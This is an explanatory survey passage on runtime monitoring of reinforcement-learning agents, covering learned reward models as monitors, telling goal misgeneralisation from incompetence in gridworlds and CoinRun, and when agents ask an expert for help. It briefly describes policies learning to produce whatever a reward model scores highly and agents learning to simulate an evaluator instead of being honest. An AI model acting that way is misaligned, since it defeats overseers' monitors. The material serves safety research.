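A reward model that fails at training policies can also still be a good monitor. For example, a model might correctly score everything a robot normally does but give a huge reward for holding the cup against the camera. A new policy trained on that reward might learn to do this, but an existing policy that never does it would get accurate scores.

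In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards that work for one policy but not for another. They trained a simulated running robot together with a reward learned from comparisons of its behaviour. When they gave the robot more practice between comparisons, it ran better, but new policies trained on the finished reward did worse. The researchers suspect that the better runner produced too few examples of poor running for the reward to learn from. The same gap could make a monitor unreliable, because a monitor has to recognise poor behaviour.

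Training new policies on a learned reward is also an inconsistent way to test it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) points out that this test cannot distinguish a bad reward from unsuccessful policy training. In Szot and colleagues' point task, policies trained on AIRL's reward ended an average of 0.53 from the goal after 5 million steps and 0.08 after 15 million. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that much longer training on a repaired reward made the policy worse in a simulation of blood glucose control.

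A better way to test a monitor is to score recorded failures and successes and compare the scores with the true outcomes. The recordings should come from situations that can occur, since learned rewards are unreliable on physically impossible events, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes.

### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, measured a reward model's errors directly. A Markov decision process is a standard way to describe a task mathematically in terms of states, actions, the effects of those actions, and rewards. In the monitored version, every action still has a reward, but the agent sees it only some of the time. For example, a watering robot might get feedback only when its owner is home. "Monitored" here means that the reward is visible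 and does not refer to an alarm.

The simulated robot moves around a 10 × 10 room with eight plants. It earns a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet plant and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In the first test of extrapolation, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. A reward model learned from that half and estimated rewards for the whole room, and the policy was trained on those estimates.

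The robot watered plants properly in both halves. The researchers compared the model's errors using a ratio:

overgeneralisation = mean squared error where rewards are hidden ÷ mean squared error where they are visible

The ratio was 1.004, so the reward model was about equally accurate in both halves. A robot that learned only from visible rewards, without a reward model, watered some plants in the right half but avoided those near the walls. In this case, extrapolating the reward worked better than extrapolating the behaviour.

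The researchers then added cacti to the right half, where watering one lost the robot 1 point. The robot's input encoded cacti differently from plants, but the robot watered them about as often as plants. The model was trained without cacti and predicted a reward for watering them. The error ratio rose to about 2 billion, but this figure is less informative than it looks. The model's error in the left half was almost zero, so dividing by it produces enormous values, and the ratio's stated uncertainty is more than 30,000 times the ratio.

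This is shared misgeneralisation in a particularly direct form, because the policy learned to water cacti from the reward model's own estimates.

### A cautious response to unfamiliar plants

To address this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' estimates should be similar for familiar plants and may differ for unfamiliar ones. To estimate a reward, the cautious method repeatedly draws N models at random and averages the k lowest estimates. For example, "1-of-10" uses the lowest of ten estimates, while "10-of-10" averages all ten.

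They tested this in a room where the robot could see the rewards for both plants and cacti in the left half. The right half also contained five unfamiliar types of plant, each with its own three-number code. The table shows how many times per episode the robot watered some of the plants in the right half.

| | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
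| Unfamiliar type 1, 0, 0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar type 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The robot with a single model watered the first unfamiliar type heavily. The researchers suggest this was because the type's code is the exact opposite of the cactus code (0, 1, 1), which made it look like a "super-plant". The cautious robots watered it much less while still looking after the ordinary plants. Most of the improvement came from simple averaging, and pessimism added a smaller amount. The single-model figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02. These numbers measure caution rather than accuracy, since leaving an unfamiliar plant dry could also be a mistake.

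A monitor could use the same method by raising an alarm when the most pessimistic models give a low score. It would probably raise more false alarms in unfamiliar situations, but the operator could treat alarms on which the models disagree as requests for a label.

The method works only if at least some of the models avoid the mistake. In the earlier cactus test, ten separately trained robots, each with its own reward model, gave cacti about as much water as plants on average, so most of those models had probably made the same error. If nearly all of the 500 models also made it, even the most pessimistic of ten would usually reward watering a cactus.

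## Telling a wrong goal from incompetence in a gridworld

A low reward score does not show why an agent failed. In CoinRun, an agent earns 0 whether it falls into a pit, runs past the coin or has no route to the coin.

The cause matters because it affects what the operator should do next. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. A clumsy robot may succeed if it tries again from a different position. A robot with the wrong goal will probably do the wrong thing again. A monitor therefore needs to measure whether the behaviour is directed at any goal, as well as whether the task is done:

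| | Directed at a goal | Not directed at a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Task fulfilled | Let the agent continue | Probably luck: accept the result, but test the agent again before relying on it |
| Task not fulfilled | Possible goal misgeneralisation: stop the agent, don't let it retry, and find out what it is pursuing | Possible capability failure: make the situation safe, then let the agent retry, hand over to a person or give it more practice |

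An agent with the wrong goal can still reach the top left cell. Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agents and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed average reward in the test levels. The agents seem to have collected the coin there by accident on their way to the end of the level. Completing a task once is therefore weak evidence that an agent has the right goal.

### Agents and devices

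Langosco and colleagues took their measure of goal-directedness from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict a stone's fall from the laws of physics but an animal's behaviour from what it wants. In the formal version, a "device" reacts to its immediate input according to a rule, and an "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal. Any behaviour can be described either way, so the method calculates which description predicts it better.

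The labels do not depend on how the system works internally. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a neural network that plays Go without planning ahead. A description of its reactions would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

Langosco and colleagues write the two descriptions as probabilities of a trajectory τ, which is the sequence of states and actions in an episode:

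p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum is over possible goals, each written as a reward function R. Each term is the probability that an agent with that goal would produce the trajectory, weighted by η_agt(R), the goal's plausibility before the behaviour is observed. The second sum does the same for reactive rules d. Such weighted sums are called mixtures.

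Under their definition, a policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. In deployment, a reward model could estimate the reward, and the two mixtures would give p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ).

### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition in a 20 × 20 grid where the only actions are moving up, down, left and right. They treated every accessible square as an equally weighted possible goal. For each goal, they assumed that the agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so they did not need to know in advance how competent the agent is. A device's only input is the type of square ahead in the direction of its last move, and it also makes errors.

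Suppose an agent takes ten steps, and each is the only best move towards one particular square. Averaging over ε gives these steps a probability of 1/11. If there are 400 possible goals, this square contributes 1/11 × 1/400, or 1 in 4,400, to the path's probability under the agent mixture. Ten random moves would produce the same path with a probability of about 1 in a million. A short, direct path can therefore be strong evidence of a goal, even when the observer did not know which goal to look for.

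The researchers scripted four kinds of path instead of recording trained policies. For goal misgeneralisation, the path took the shortest route to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. For capability failure, the path started somewhere unfamiliar and moved at random for 50 steps, unless it reached a memorised route, which it then followed to the goal. The table gives negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

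| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, then:

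P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D))

A and D are the negative log probabilities for the agent and device explanations. For the path to the old position, A − D is −15.9, so the agent explanation is about 8 million times as probable as the device explanation. For the wandering path, A − D is 3, which gives the agent explanation a probability of about 0.05. The published figure of 0.0674 is slightly higher, probably because the table rounds A and D to whole numbers (72 and 69).

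The path to the old position earns low reward and looks like the work of an agent, so it counts as goal misgeneralisation. The wandering path counts as a capability failure, but the evidence for this is weaker than the label suggests. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, which is almost exactly the device's score. Neither explanation predicted the moves better than chance, and the device explanation was preferred only because its score was slightly less bad. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result from a random walk of 100 steps, where the device scored 141.6 and the agent 144.1, against 138.6 for chance.

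A monitor could therefore include chance as a third explanation. If chance fits best, the agent is probably lost, whereas an agent best explained by a reactive rule may be working normally. Orseau and colleagues' test classed a system that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, scoring it 20.1 as a device and 45.6 as an agent, but a cleaning robot that follows walls may be doing its job.

The test also works when the agent is somewhat clumsy. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, the path took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the agent explanation still scored better, at 72.0 against 83.5.

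### What stands in the way of wider use

The scripted paths were clean examples of each failure, so the gridworld results do not show how often the test would misclassify a real policy. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define, that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that the framework does not naturally fit multi-agent systems.

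The prior matters because every extra goal reduces the weight of the others. With 400 equally weighted goals, the agent explanation starts with a penalty of ln 400, or about 6. With a margin of 15.9, the list would need more than 3 billion goals before the device explanation scored higher, assuming none of the added goals explained the path any better. But a household robot could have at least that many goals if each can specify an object, a place and an order of events.

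The amount of computation required is a more immediate obstacle, because the test has to work out the best move towards every candidate goal from every position on the path. This is easy in a small grid, but in a game such as CoinRun it would mean finding or training a good policy for each goal.

For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues used a much simpler rule. They counted dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, and reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralisation. They measured capability failures in the training levels and goal misgeneralisation in levels with randomly placed coins, so they did not use the rule to sort a single set of failed episodes into the two types.

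A monitor would have to tell a wrong goal from incompetence, and some episodes would mislead it. If an agent ran past an easily accessible coin and died at the next obstacle, the rule would classify the failure as incompetence, although the agent had already ignored the coin. The rule also works only because the researchers knew which proxy to look for. If the agent had learned to head for some other landmark and stopped there, the rule would have classified it as stuck.

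### Could the agent have done the task?

Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition, which applies to any learning system. A system has misgeneralised its goal if it meets all of these conditions in the new setting:

- it has the capabilities needed for the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't include the first condition. Suppose an agent can reach a coin only with a kind of jump it has never learned, and it runs to the end of the level instead. Under their definition, this is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent is pursuing a goal but earns no reward. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which studies whether training can make an AI system answer honestly, also requires the system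 to be robustly capable in the new situations, so that failing to pursue the correct goal isn't just a capability failure.

Shah and colleagues provisionally define a capability as something the system can quickly be tuned to do well, compared with learning it from scratch. The IMAGINE agent that brought food to plants already brought water about half the time, so it could probably learn to do so reliably with little practice. Its failure would then count as goal misgeneralisation, with "bring the plant a supply" as the goal. This doesn't imply that the agent wants anything or represents a goal internally, because their definition of goal misgeneralisation concerns only behaviour.

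A monitor can't retrain an agent in the middle of an episode, so this test has to wait until after the alarm. Shah and colleagues also looked for two simpler signs when choosing their examples. The system should visibly retain some capabilities, and it should score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task. An operator could look for both signs in a recording.

### Mixed goals and harmless detours

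Some agents don't fit into any single cell of the table. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world with monsters, where it could also pick up shields. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present almost throughout. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It still collected apples, but fewer than an agent trained on longer episodes. Its behaviour fits a goal somewhere between "collect apples, and shields when there are monsters" and "always prefer shields". Whether this counts as a failure depends on how low the reward has to be, and neither definition sets a threshold.

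An agent may also change direction partway through. Orseau and colleagues scripted a path that headed for one balloon and then switched to another. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation's 64.5. When they allowed the goal to change, the agent explanation scored 30.3, much better than the device explanation. Langosco and colleagues did not allow the goal to change in their gridworld, so a robot that interrupted its task to recharge might look incompetent under their version of the test.

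Allowing the goal to change creates the opposite problem. While the robot is heading for the charger, its behaviour is clearly directed and the task is not done, so it falls in the cell for goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for a successor to the agents-and-devices test. Its measure compares how well a goal predicts a system's actions with how well random guessing does. If a mouse moves towards cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it otherwise, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, and guessing between the two directions has −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

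They show that if a system's actions can affect a final goal only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the final goal. The measure can therefore fail to distinguish a necessary step from a final goal. A monitor that checks for wrong goals too early could stop an agent for doing something the task requires.

Watching an agent for longer can sometimes show whether it has a wrong goal or is incompetent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A monitor could not have identified the wrong goal from the first few keys, but the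 detour for surplus keys suggests that the agent had learned to value keys for themselves.

A wrong goal can also cause a nearly harmless detour. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten examples of solving sums with two unknown values, in which the model asks the user for each value before answering. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and then answered correctly. They describe the learned goal as asking at least one question before answering. A reward model that scores only the final answer would give this response full marks. One that also penalises needless questions would give it a lower score, but an operator would be unlikely to want that score to trigger the kind of alarm that stops a robot.

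### Scoring one episode against several goals

A goal-conditioned reward model, such as IMAGINE's, takes a goal as an input along with the episode. A monitor could therefore score the same episode against the intended goal and several alternatives, without solving a planning problem for each one. In CoinRun, the results might read as follows:

| "Collect the coin" | "Reach the right-hand end" | Interpretation |
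|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Success |
| High | High | Success, but no evidence about which goal the agent has |
| Low | High | Evidence of a wrong goal |
| Low | Low | Incompetence, an impossible level or a goal that is not on the list |

This proposed method is untested. The closest experiment is in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which used hand-written rewards instead of a learned reward model. In one of its mazes, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top left corner during training. The researchers scored each trained policy separately on reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. Policies from standard training scored well on the cheese when it was in the corner, but when it was elsewhere they scored well on the corner instead, which indicated a wrong goal rather than incompetence. This pattern persisted until about 10% of the training levels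 had the cheese away from the corner.

Those scores were averages over many levels and served to evaluate training methods. A runtime monitor would have to judge one episode at a time, using a reward model that makes mistakes. If a failed episode has a 5% chance of a false high score on each of ten alternative goals, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false high score is 40%. The monitor would then often report a wrong goal when the agent was merely incompetent.

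Some alternative goals are also easy to fulfil by accident. An agent that wanders at random always ends up somewhere, so "go to that square" will fit its final position. The monitor should therefore give more weight to goals that an incompetent agent would rarely achieve. MacDermott and colleagues found that their measure of goal-directedness behaves this way. When they enlarged the target area in a small grid from one square to as many as four, an optimal agent scored lower because more policies could do well on the easier task. They also warn that if a goal can be any sequence of actions, every deterministic policy will appear perfectly goal-directed. The alternatives should therefore describe outcomes, such as where an object ends up.

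A reward model also has to tell the listed goals apart, and one trained only on the original CoinRun levels might not be able to. The same requirement applies when a robot neatly moves the wrong object.

An agent trained on the reward model's own scores may have learned a goal that this method can't detect. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. Similarly, a policy could learn to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, and would then get a high score for the intended goal whether or not it had done the task.

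### Predicting which goals to check

The list of alternatives is useful only if it includes the goal that the agent learned. Brown and Young found surprisingly consistent preferences in their maze agents, and also tried to predict those preferences from the agents' training. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Many of the 298 agents had a second stage of training with a different object, and some also trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

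Brown and Young's method gives each object a value that depends on its colour and shape, then simulates how training would change those values. After one stage of training on object g, without a distractor and starting from values of zero, the predicted value of another object x is approximately:

value(x) = (1/τ) × sim(x, g) / sim(g, g)

Here sim is a similarity measure fitted to the agents' choices, and τ is a fitted constant that reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals (not the trajectory τ in the earlier formulas). With the published similarities, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond about 29%. For an agent trained on red crosses, "go to any cross" should therefore rank above "go to anything red" on the list.

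The method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young excluded near-ties, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of cases. This fell to 79.0% when they also excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the agents used to fit the method, but it worked almost as well on others. The table gives the average mismatch between predicted and observed choices, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 is a perfect match).

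| Prediction | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 |
| Using only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| Full method, fitted to one-stage agents and tested on two-stage agents | 0.185 |
| Full method, tested on training histories left out of the fitting | 0.153 |
| Full method, tested on the agents used for fitting | 0.151 |
| Separate values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

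Agents continued to value the colour and shape of their first object after training on a second one. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. A developer should therefore include goals from every stage of training in the list, not just the most recent.

These predictions may not carry over to other kinds of agent. Brown and Young used small mazes, one network design and a single training run for each history. In their mazes, shape usually influenced agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in a different maze game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way.

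## Why CoinRun agents ask for help too late

Training a separate reward model takes work, and an operator could skip it if signals the policy already produces, such as how strongly it favours one action over the others, warned of failures well enough. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several of these signals in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. The agent could hand its next move to an expert whenever a warning score crossed a threshold.

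### How the agent asks

The researchers trained two agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The weak agent trained on ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. The expert, which stood in for a human supervisor, trained on levels with the coin in a random place. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Each time it asked for help, the expert supplied a single move.

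Five of the warning scores came from the weak agent's action probabilities. Its network gives each action a a raw score z_a, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Two methods asked for help if the highest probability or the highest logit was low. Two others checked the probability or logit of the action the agent had sampled. The fifth used entropy, H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is high when the probability is spread over many actions. For example, the entropy is 0.38 if an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and 1.08 if the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

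Helping takes a supervisor's time, but how much that matters depends on the application, so the researchers did not subtract a fixed penalty for help from the reward. Instead, they compared methods when they asked for help on the same share of steps. Without this control, an agent could look good by asking constantly and letting the expert play the level.

The thresholds came from the weak agent's scores on its training levels. A threshold that would have triggered requests on 20% of training steps also triggered them on about 20% of test steps, and the same held for other percentages. Moving the coin had therefore not made the policy noticeably less certain overall, so an operator tracking its average confidence would have seen nothing unusual.

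### Confident at the coin, uncertain at the wall

All five methods collected the coin more often than the weak agent did alone, even when they rarely asked for help, and none was significantly better than the others. But most requests for help came at the far right wall, after the agent had missed the coin. It seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended when the agent touched the coin beside that wall, so it had almost no practice at acting after it got there. Its action probabilities could be uncertain there even if nothing in the network registered that the coin was missing. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar agent jumping against the wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind the agent.

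In the middle of the level, the agent had plenty of practice at running right, and it kept doing so confidently. The scores measured how clearly the policy preferred one action, but the benefit of asking depends on how much better the expert's move would be:

benefit of asking = Q(s, expert's move) − Q(s, agent's move)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected reward after making move a in situation s. Entropy may be high when two ways around an obstacle are equally good, even though the benefit is zero. It may also be low when the agent is about to run past the coin and the benefit is large. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about handing over decisions in general. The best rule also takes the expert's performance into account, so it does not always hand over where the model is most uncertain.

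### Unusual images and random requests

The researchers next tried to detect the misplaced coin as an anomaly. They used Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible, then scores new inputs by their distance from the sphere's centre. They trained one version on raw screen images from ordinary levels and another on the weak agent's internal features (the outputs of its network's second-to-last layer) from those levels.

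The image version barely outperformed the action-based scores. The coin covers very few pixels, and the researchers suspect that differences in background, ground colour and monsters outweighed it. The feature version did clearly better and asked for help throughout the level, but its requests did not correlate with the appearance of the coin.

Neither version beat an agent that asked at random, with the same probability on every step. Random asking was about as good as the anomaly detectors and significantly better than all five action-based scores. Trinh and colleagues think this is because random requests also come early in the level, when the expert can still steer the agent towards the coin. If an agent took 20 steps to approach the coin and asked with a 10% probability on each step, it would have an 88% chance of getting at least one expert move.

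Random requests for help would be useless as an alarm because they carry no information about whether the agent is failing. A burst of uncertainty at the wall might be a better alarm, since an agent that stands there while the episode continues has almost certainly missed the coin. The experiment measured how often the agent got the coin with help, not how well each score separated failed episodes from successful ones. An operator who only wants a record of failures could perhaps use the signal at the wall, but it comes too late to prevent the first mistake.

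### Two monitors trained on the test levels

To measure the room for improvement, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train two reference monitors directly on levels with randomly placed coins. At every step, each monitor chose between the weak agent's move and the expert's. One took the screen image as input and the other took the weak agent's features. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone.

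| Monitor's input | Asked with the coin present | Asked with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Every test level contains a coin, so "present" presumably means visible on the screen. The image monitor handed control to the expert only then and left almost 90% of moves to the weak agent, so a few expert moves at the right moments were evidently enough.

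The feature monitor mostly called the expert near ledges, where the expert could choose between walking and jumping. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, and the weak agent sometimes jumped over them. Calling the expert at every ledge would therefore often get the agent to the coin, even if the monitor had no information about where the coin was.

Both monitors were trained on the kind of levels used to test them, which would rarely be possible before deployment, so their results are upper bounds. The image monitor's success does not show that a monitor trained only on ordinary levels would react to a misplaced coin.

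### Is the coin missing from the policy's features?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin, which would explain why the methods based on its internal state failed to ask for help in time. The feature monitor's behaviour supports this conclusion but does not prove it. The monitor asked more than twice as often when the coin was absent, so its requests were correlated with the coin's presence. Differences in scenery could be the cause, but if, for example, coins were often on ledges and the monitor asked near ledges, we would expect more requests with the coin present. A monitor trained by reinforcement learning may also not learn to use information in its input if another cue works well enough.

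The behavioural evidence is mixed too. Langosco and colleagues' agent collected the coin somewhat more often than it would have by accident, which suggests that the coin had some influence. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, against 55.50% for a program that randomly moved and jumped to the right. They think the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards could explain the gap, and their recordings show the agent moving past the coin.

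*Understanding RL Vision* examined the network of a CoinRun agent trained on ordinary levels for about 2 billion steps and found a coin-detecting feature in the third of its five convolutional (image-processing) layers. A yellow-brown background shape next to a wall, apparently mistaken for a coin, briefly raised the agent's estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%, so some information about coins reached at least one of the network's outputs. But that agent trained for far longer than Langosco and colleagues' agent, and on a slightly different version of the game. A detector that learned from coins beside a wall may also respond less reliably to coins elsewhere.

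A maze agent is a clearer example of a network that represents the intended goal without always pursuing it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with cheese near the top right corner. The agent failed to reach the cheese in about 29% of about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Yet 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through its network tracked the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

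The maze agent had to locate its cheese, which could be anywhere in a five-by-five area, to finish the maze. The CoinRun agent could finish every training level by running to the wall, so it had less need to learn about the coin. A network may also detect an object in its middle layers but discard the information before the second-to-last layer, where Trinh and colleagues took their features. Those features most likely contained little usable information about a misplaced coin. Researchers could check this directly by training a simple classifier to predict from the features whether the coin is on the screen, using scenes with similar ledges and walls.

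The researchers also attribute the failure to PPO, which they say doesn't capture parts of the world not immediately relevant to the reward. This explanation is a little too broad, because the game rewarded only the coin. In training, however, the wall predicted the reward just as well.

### What a monitor needs from its input

Suppose φ(s) is the list of features that the policy computes from a situation s, and a monitor calculates its score m from those features alone. If an empty ledge and a ledge with a coin produce the same features, the monitor has to give them the same score:

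φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies m(φ(s₁)) = m(φ(s₂))

Training cannot overcome this limit, even with labels for both situations. The action-based scores have the same limit because the network computes the action probabilities from these features.

If the two lists of features differ slightly, a monitor trained on labelled examples might learn to use the difference, but an anomaly detector would probably miss it among larger variations. In practice, a monitor built on policy features is least reliable where training gave the policy no incentive to distinguish success from failure. Goal misgeneralisation arises from the same missing incentive.

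Policy features can usefully filter out novelty that doesn't matter, which is why *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* looks for anomalies in a robot policy's features. They don't always filter it out well, though. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), a detector that used an ordinary policy's features still reacted sharply when the researchers changed the colour of a table. When they trained the features to hide such changes, to help the policy generalise, the detector registered no change in the sequence. Making a policy ignore a change can also hide the change from a monitor that depends on the policy.

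A reward model that takes the screen image avoids this problem, but Deep SVDD's poor result with images shows that having the coin in the input is not enough. The model also needs labelled examples of coins left behind. Even then, a model that detects only whether the agent has collected the coin will not prevent the agent from running past it. The monitor would have to predict that the agent is about to miss the coin in order to ask for help in time.

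### Later work on when to hand over

Several of the same researchers extended the experiment to 19 simulated environments, including grid mazes, arcade games and robot tasks. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, charged the agent for help by reducing its reward on each step that it gave the expert control:

r = R(s, a) − α × R̄

R̄ is approximately the expert's average reward per step, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for using the expert. At α = 1, an agent that always uses the expert earns about zero on average. Performance was averaged over a range of penalties.

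No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. Action-based scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun experiment. Among reference monitors trained on the test environments, those whose inputs included the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that used only the agent's features or action probabilities. The advantage was small in the grid mazes, where the agent's features already contained most of the relevant information.

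The study's version of CoinRun moved from easy levels to hard ones and did not separate the coin from the wall, so it mainly tested whether an agent can recognise its own lack of skill. Policy signals may be more useful for detecting this. In a task where a robot packed pairs of objects into boxes, a reference monitor that used only the robot's action probabilities scored 0.83, while the best method without access to the test conditions scored 0.73. The probabilities contained useful information that simple thresholds had missed.

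An alarm can also seem to detect a problem when it is responding to how long an episode has lasted. The requests for help at CoinRun's wall show how easily this could happen. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) guards against this by comparing anomaly scores with scores from normal episodes at the same step. It tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. Several detected corrupted observations accurately, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect.

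Language-model agents now use similar rules to hand work to stronger models. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over the step if the small model's uncertainty crosses a threshold. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) keeps a running estimate of whether the small model will eventually succeed, and uses it to decide at each step whether to hand over. The estimate can draw on signals such as the small model's uncertainty about its next word. A confident agent with the wrong goal could mislead either system, but the second could probably also include a separate reward model's score in its estimate.

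Asking late is worst when the agent can't undo its mistake. A CoinRun agent at the wall can often turn back for the coin, but a robot that has dropped a glass cannot restore it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies agents that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. It multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99% safe on each of 100 steps has a 37% chance of getting through all of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to agents that must also earn reward. Its guarantees depend on a measure of how similar two situations are. If a developer based that measure on features that omit the coin, a ledge with a coin would count as the same situation as an empty ledge.

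## The CoinRun critic that shared the agent's mistake

The CoinRun agent's action probabilities were a poor warning that it was about to miss the coin, but PPO also trains a critic to estimate future reward from the same screens. If that estimate fell whenever the agent ran past a coin, an operator could use it as a monitor without training another model. Langosco and colleagues examined what the critic responded to and found that it had also learned a wrong goal.

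### What raised the critic's estimate

The researchers compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

It is reasonable for the critic's estimate to rise near the end of a training level, because the agent will soon touch the coin. But the estimate also stays high when there is no coin, which is a mistake. If an agent has left the coin behind and won't turn back, the correct value is 0.

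The researchers calculated how sensitive the critic's output was to small changes in each pixel. The output was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, and sometimes it was also sensitive to enemies and buzzsaws. The researchers accept that the coin may still have had some influence, but the wall fits both results better than the coin does.

An alarm triggered by a low critic value would therefore not go off at the wall, where the agent has already failed, or earlier in the level, as the agent ran past the coin.

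### A wall the agent could walk through

On the evidence so far, the policy and the critic could both have learned the goal "reach the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. A policy aimed at the wall would stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time. Yet the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had been in training.

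The policy had apparently learned "move right" and the critic "be at the wall", but neither had learned "get the coin". They learned different goals even though the critic's estimates had guided the policy's training and both used the same image-processing network. The researchers attribute the difference to inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This may be because predicting an imminent reward requires recognising the end of the level, whereas a policy can do well by moving right almost everywhere.

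A monitor could look for this kind of disagreement. One standard measure is the temporal-difference error, which compares the critic's estimates before and after a step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

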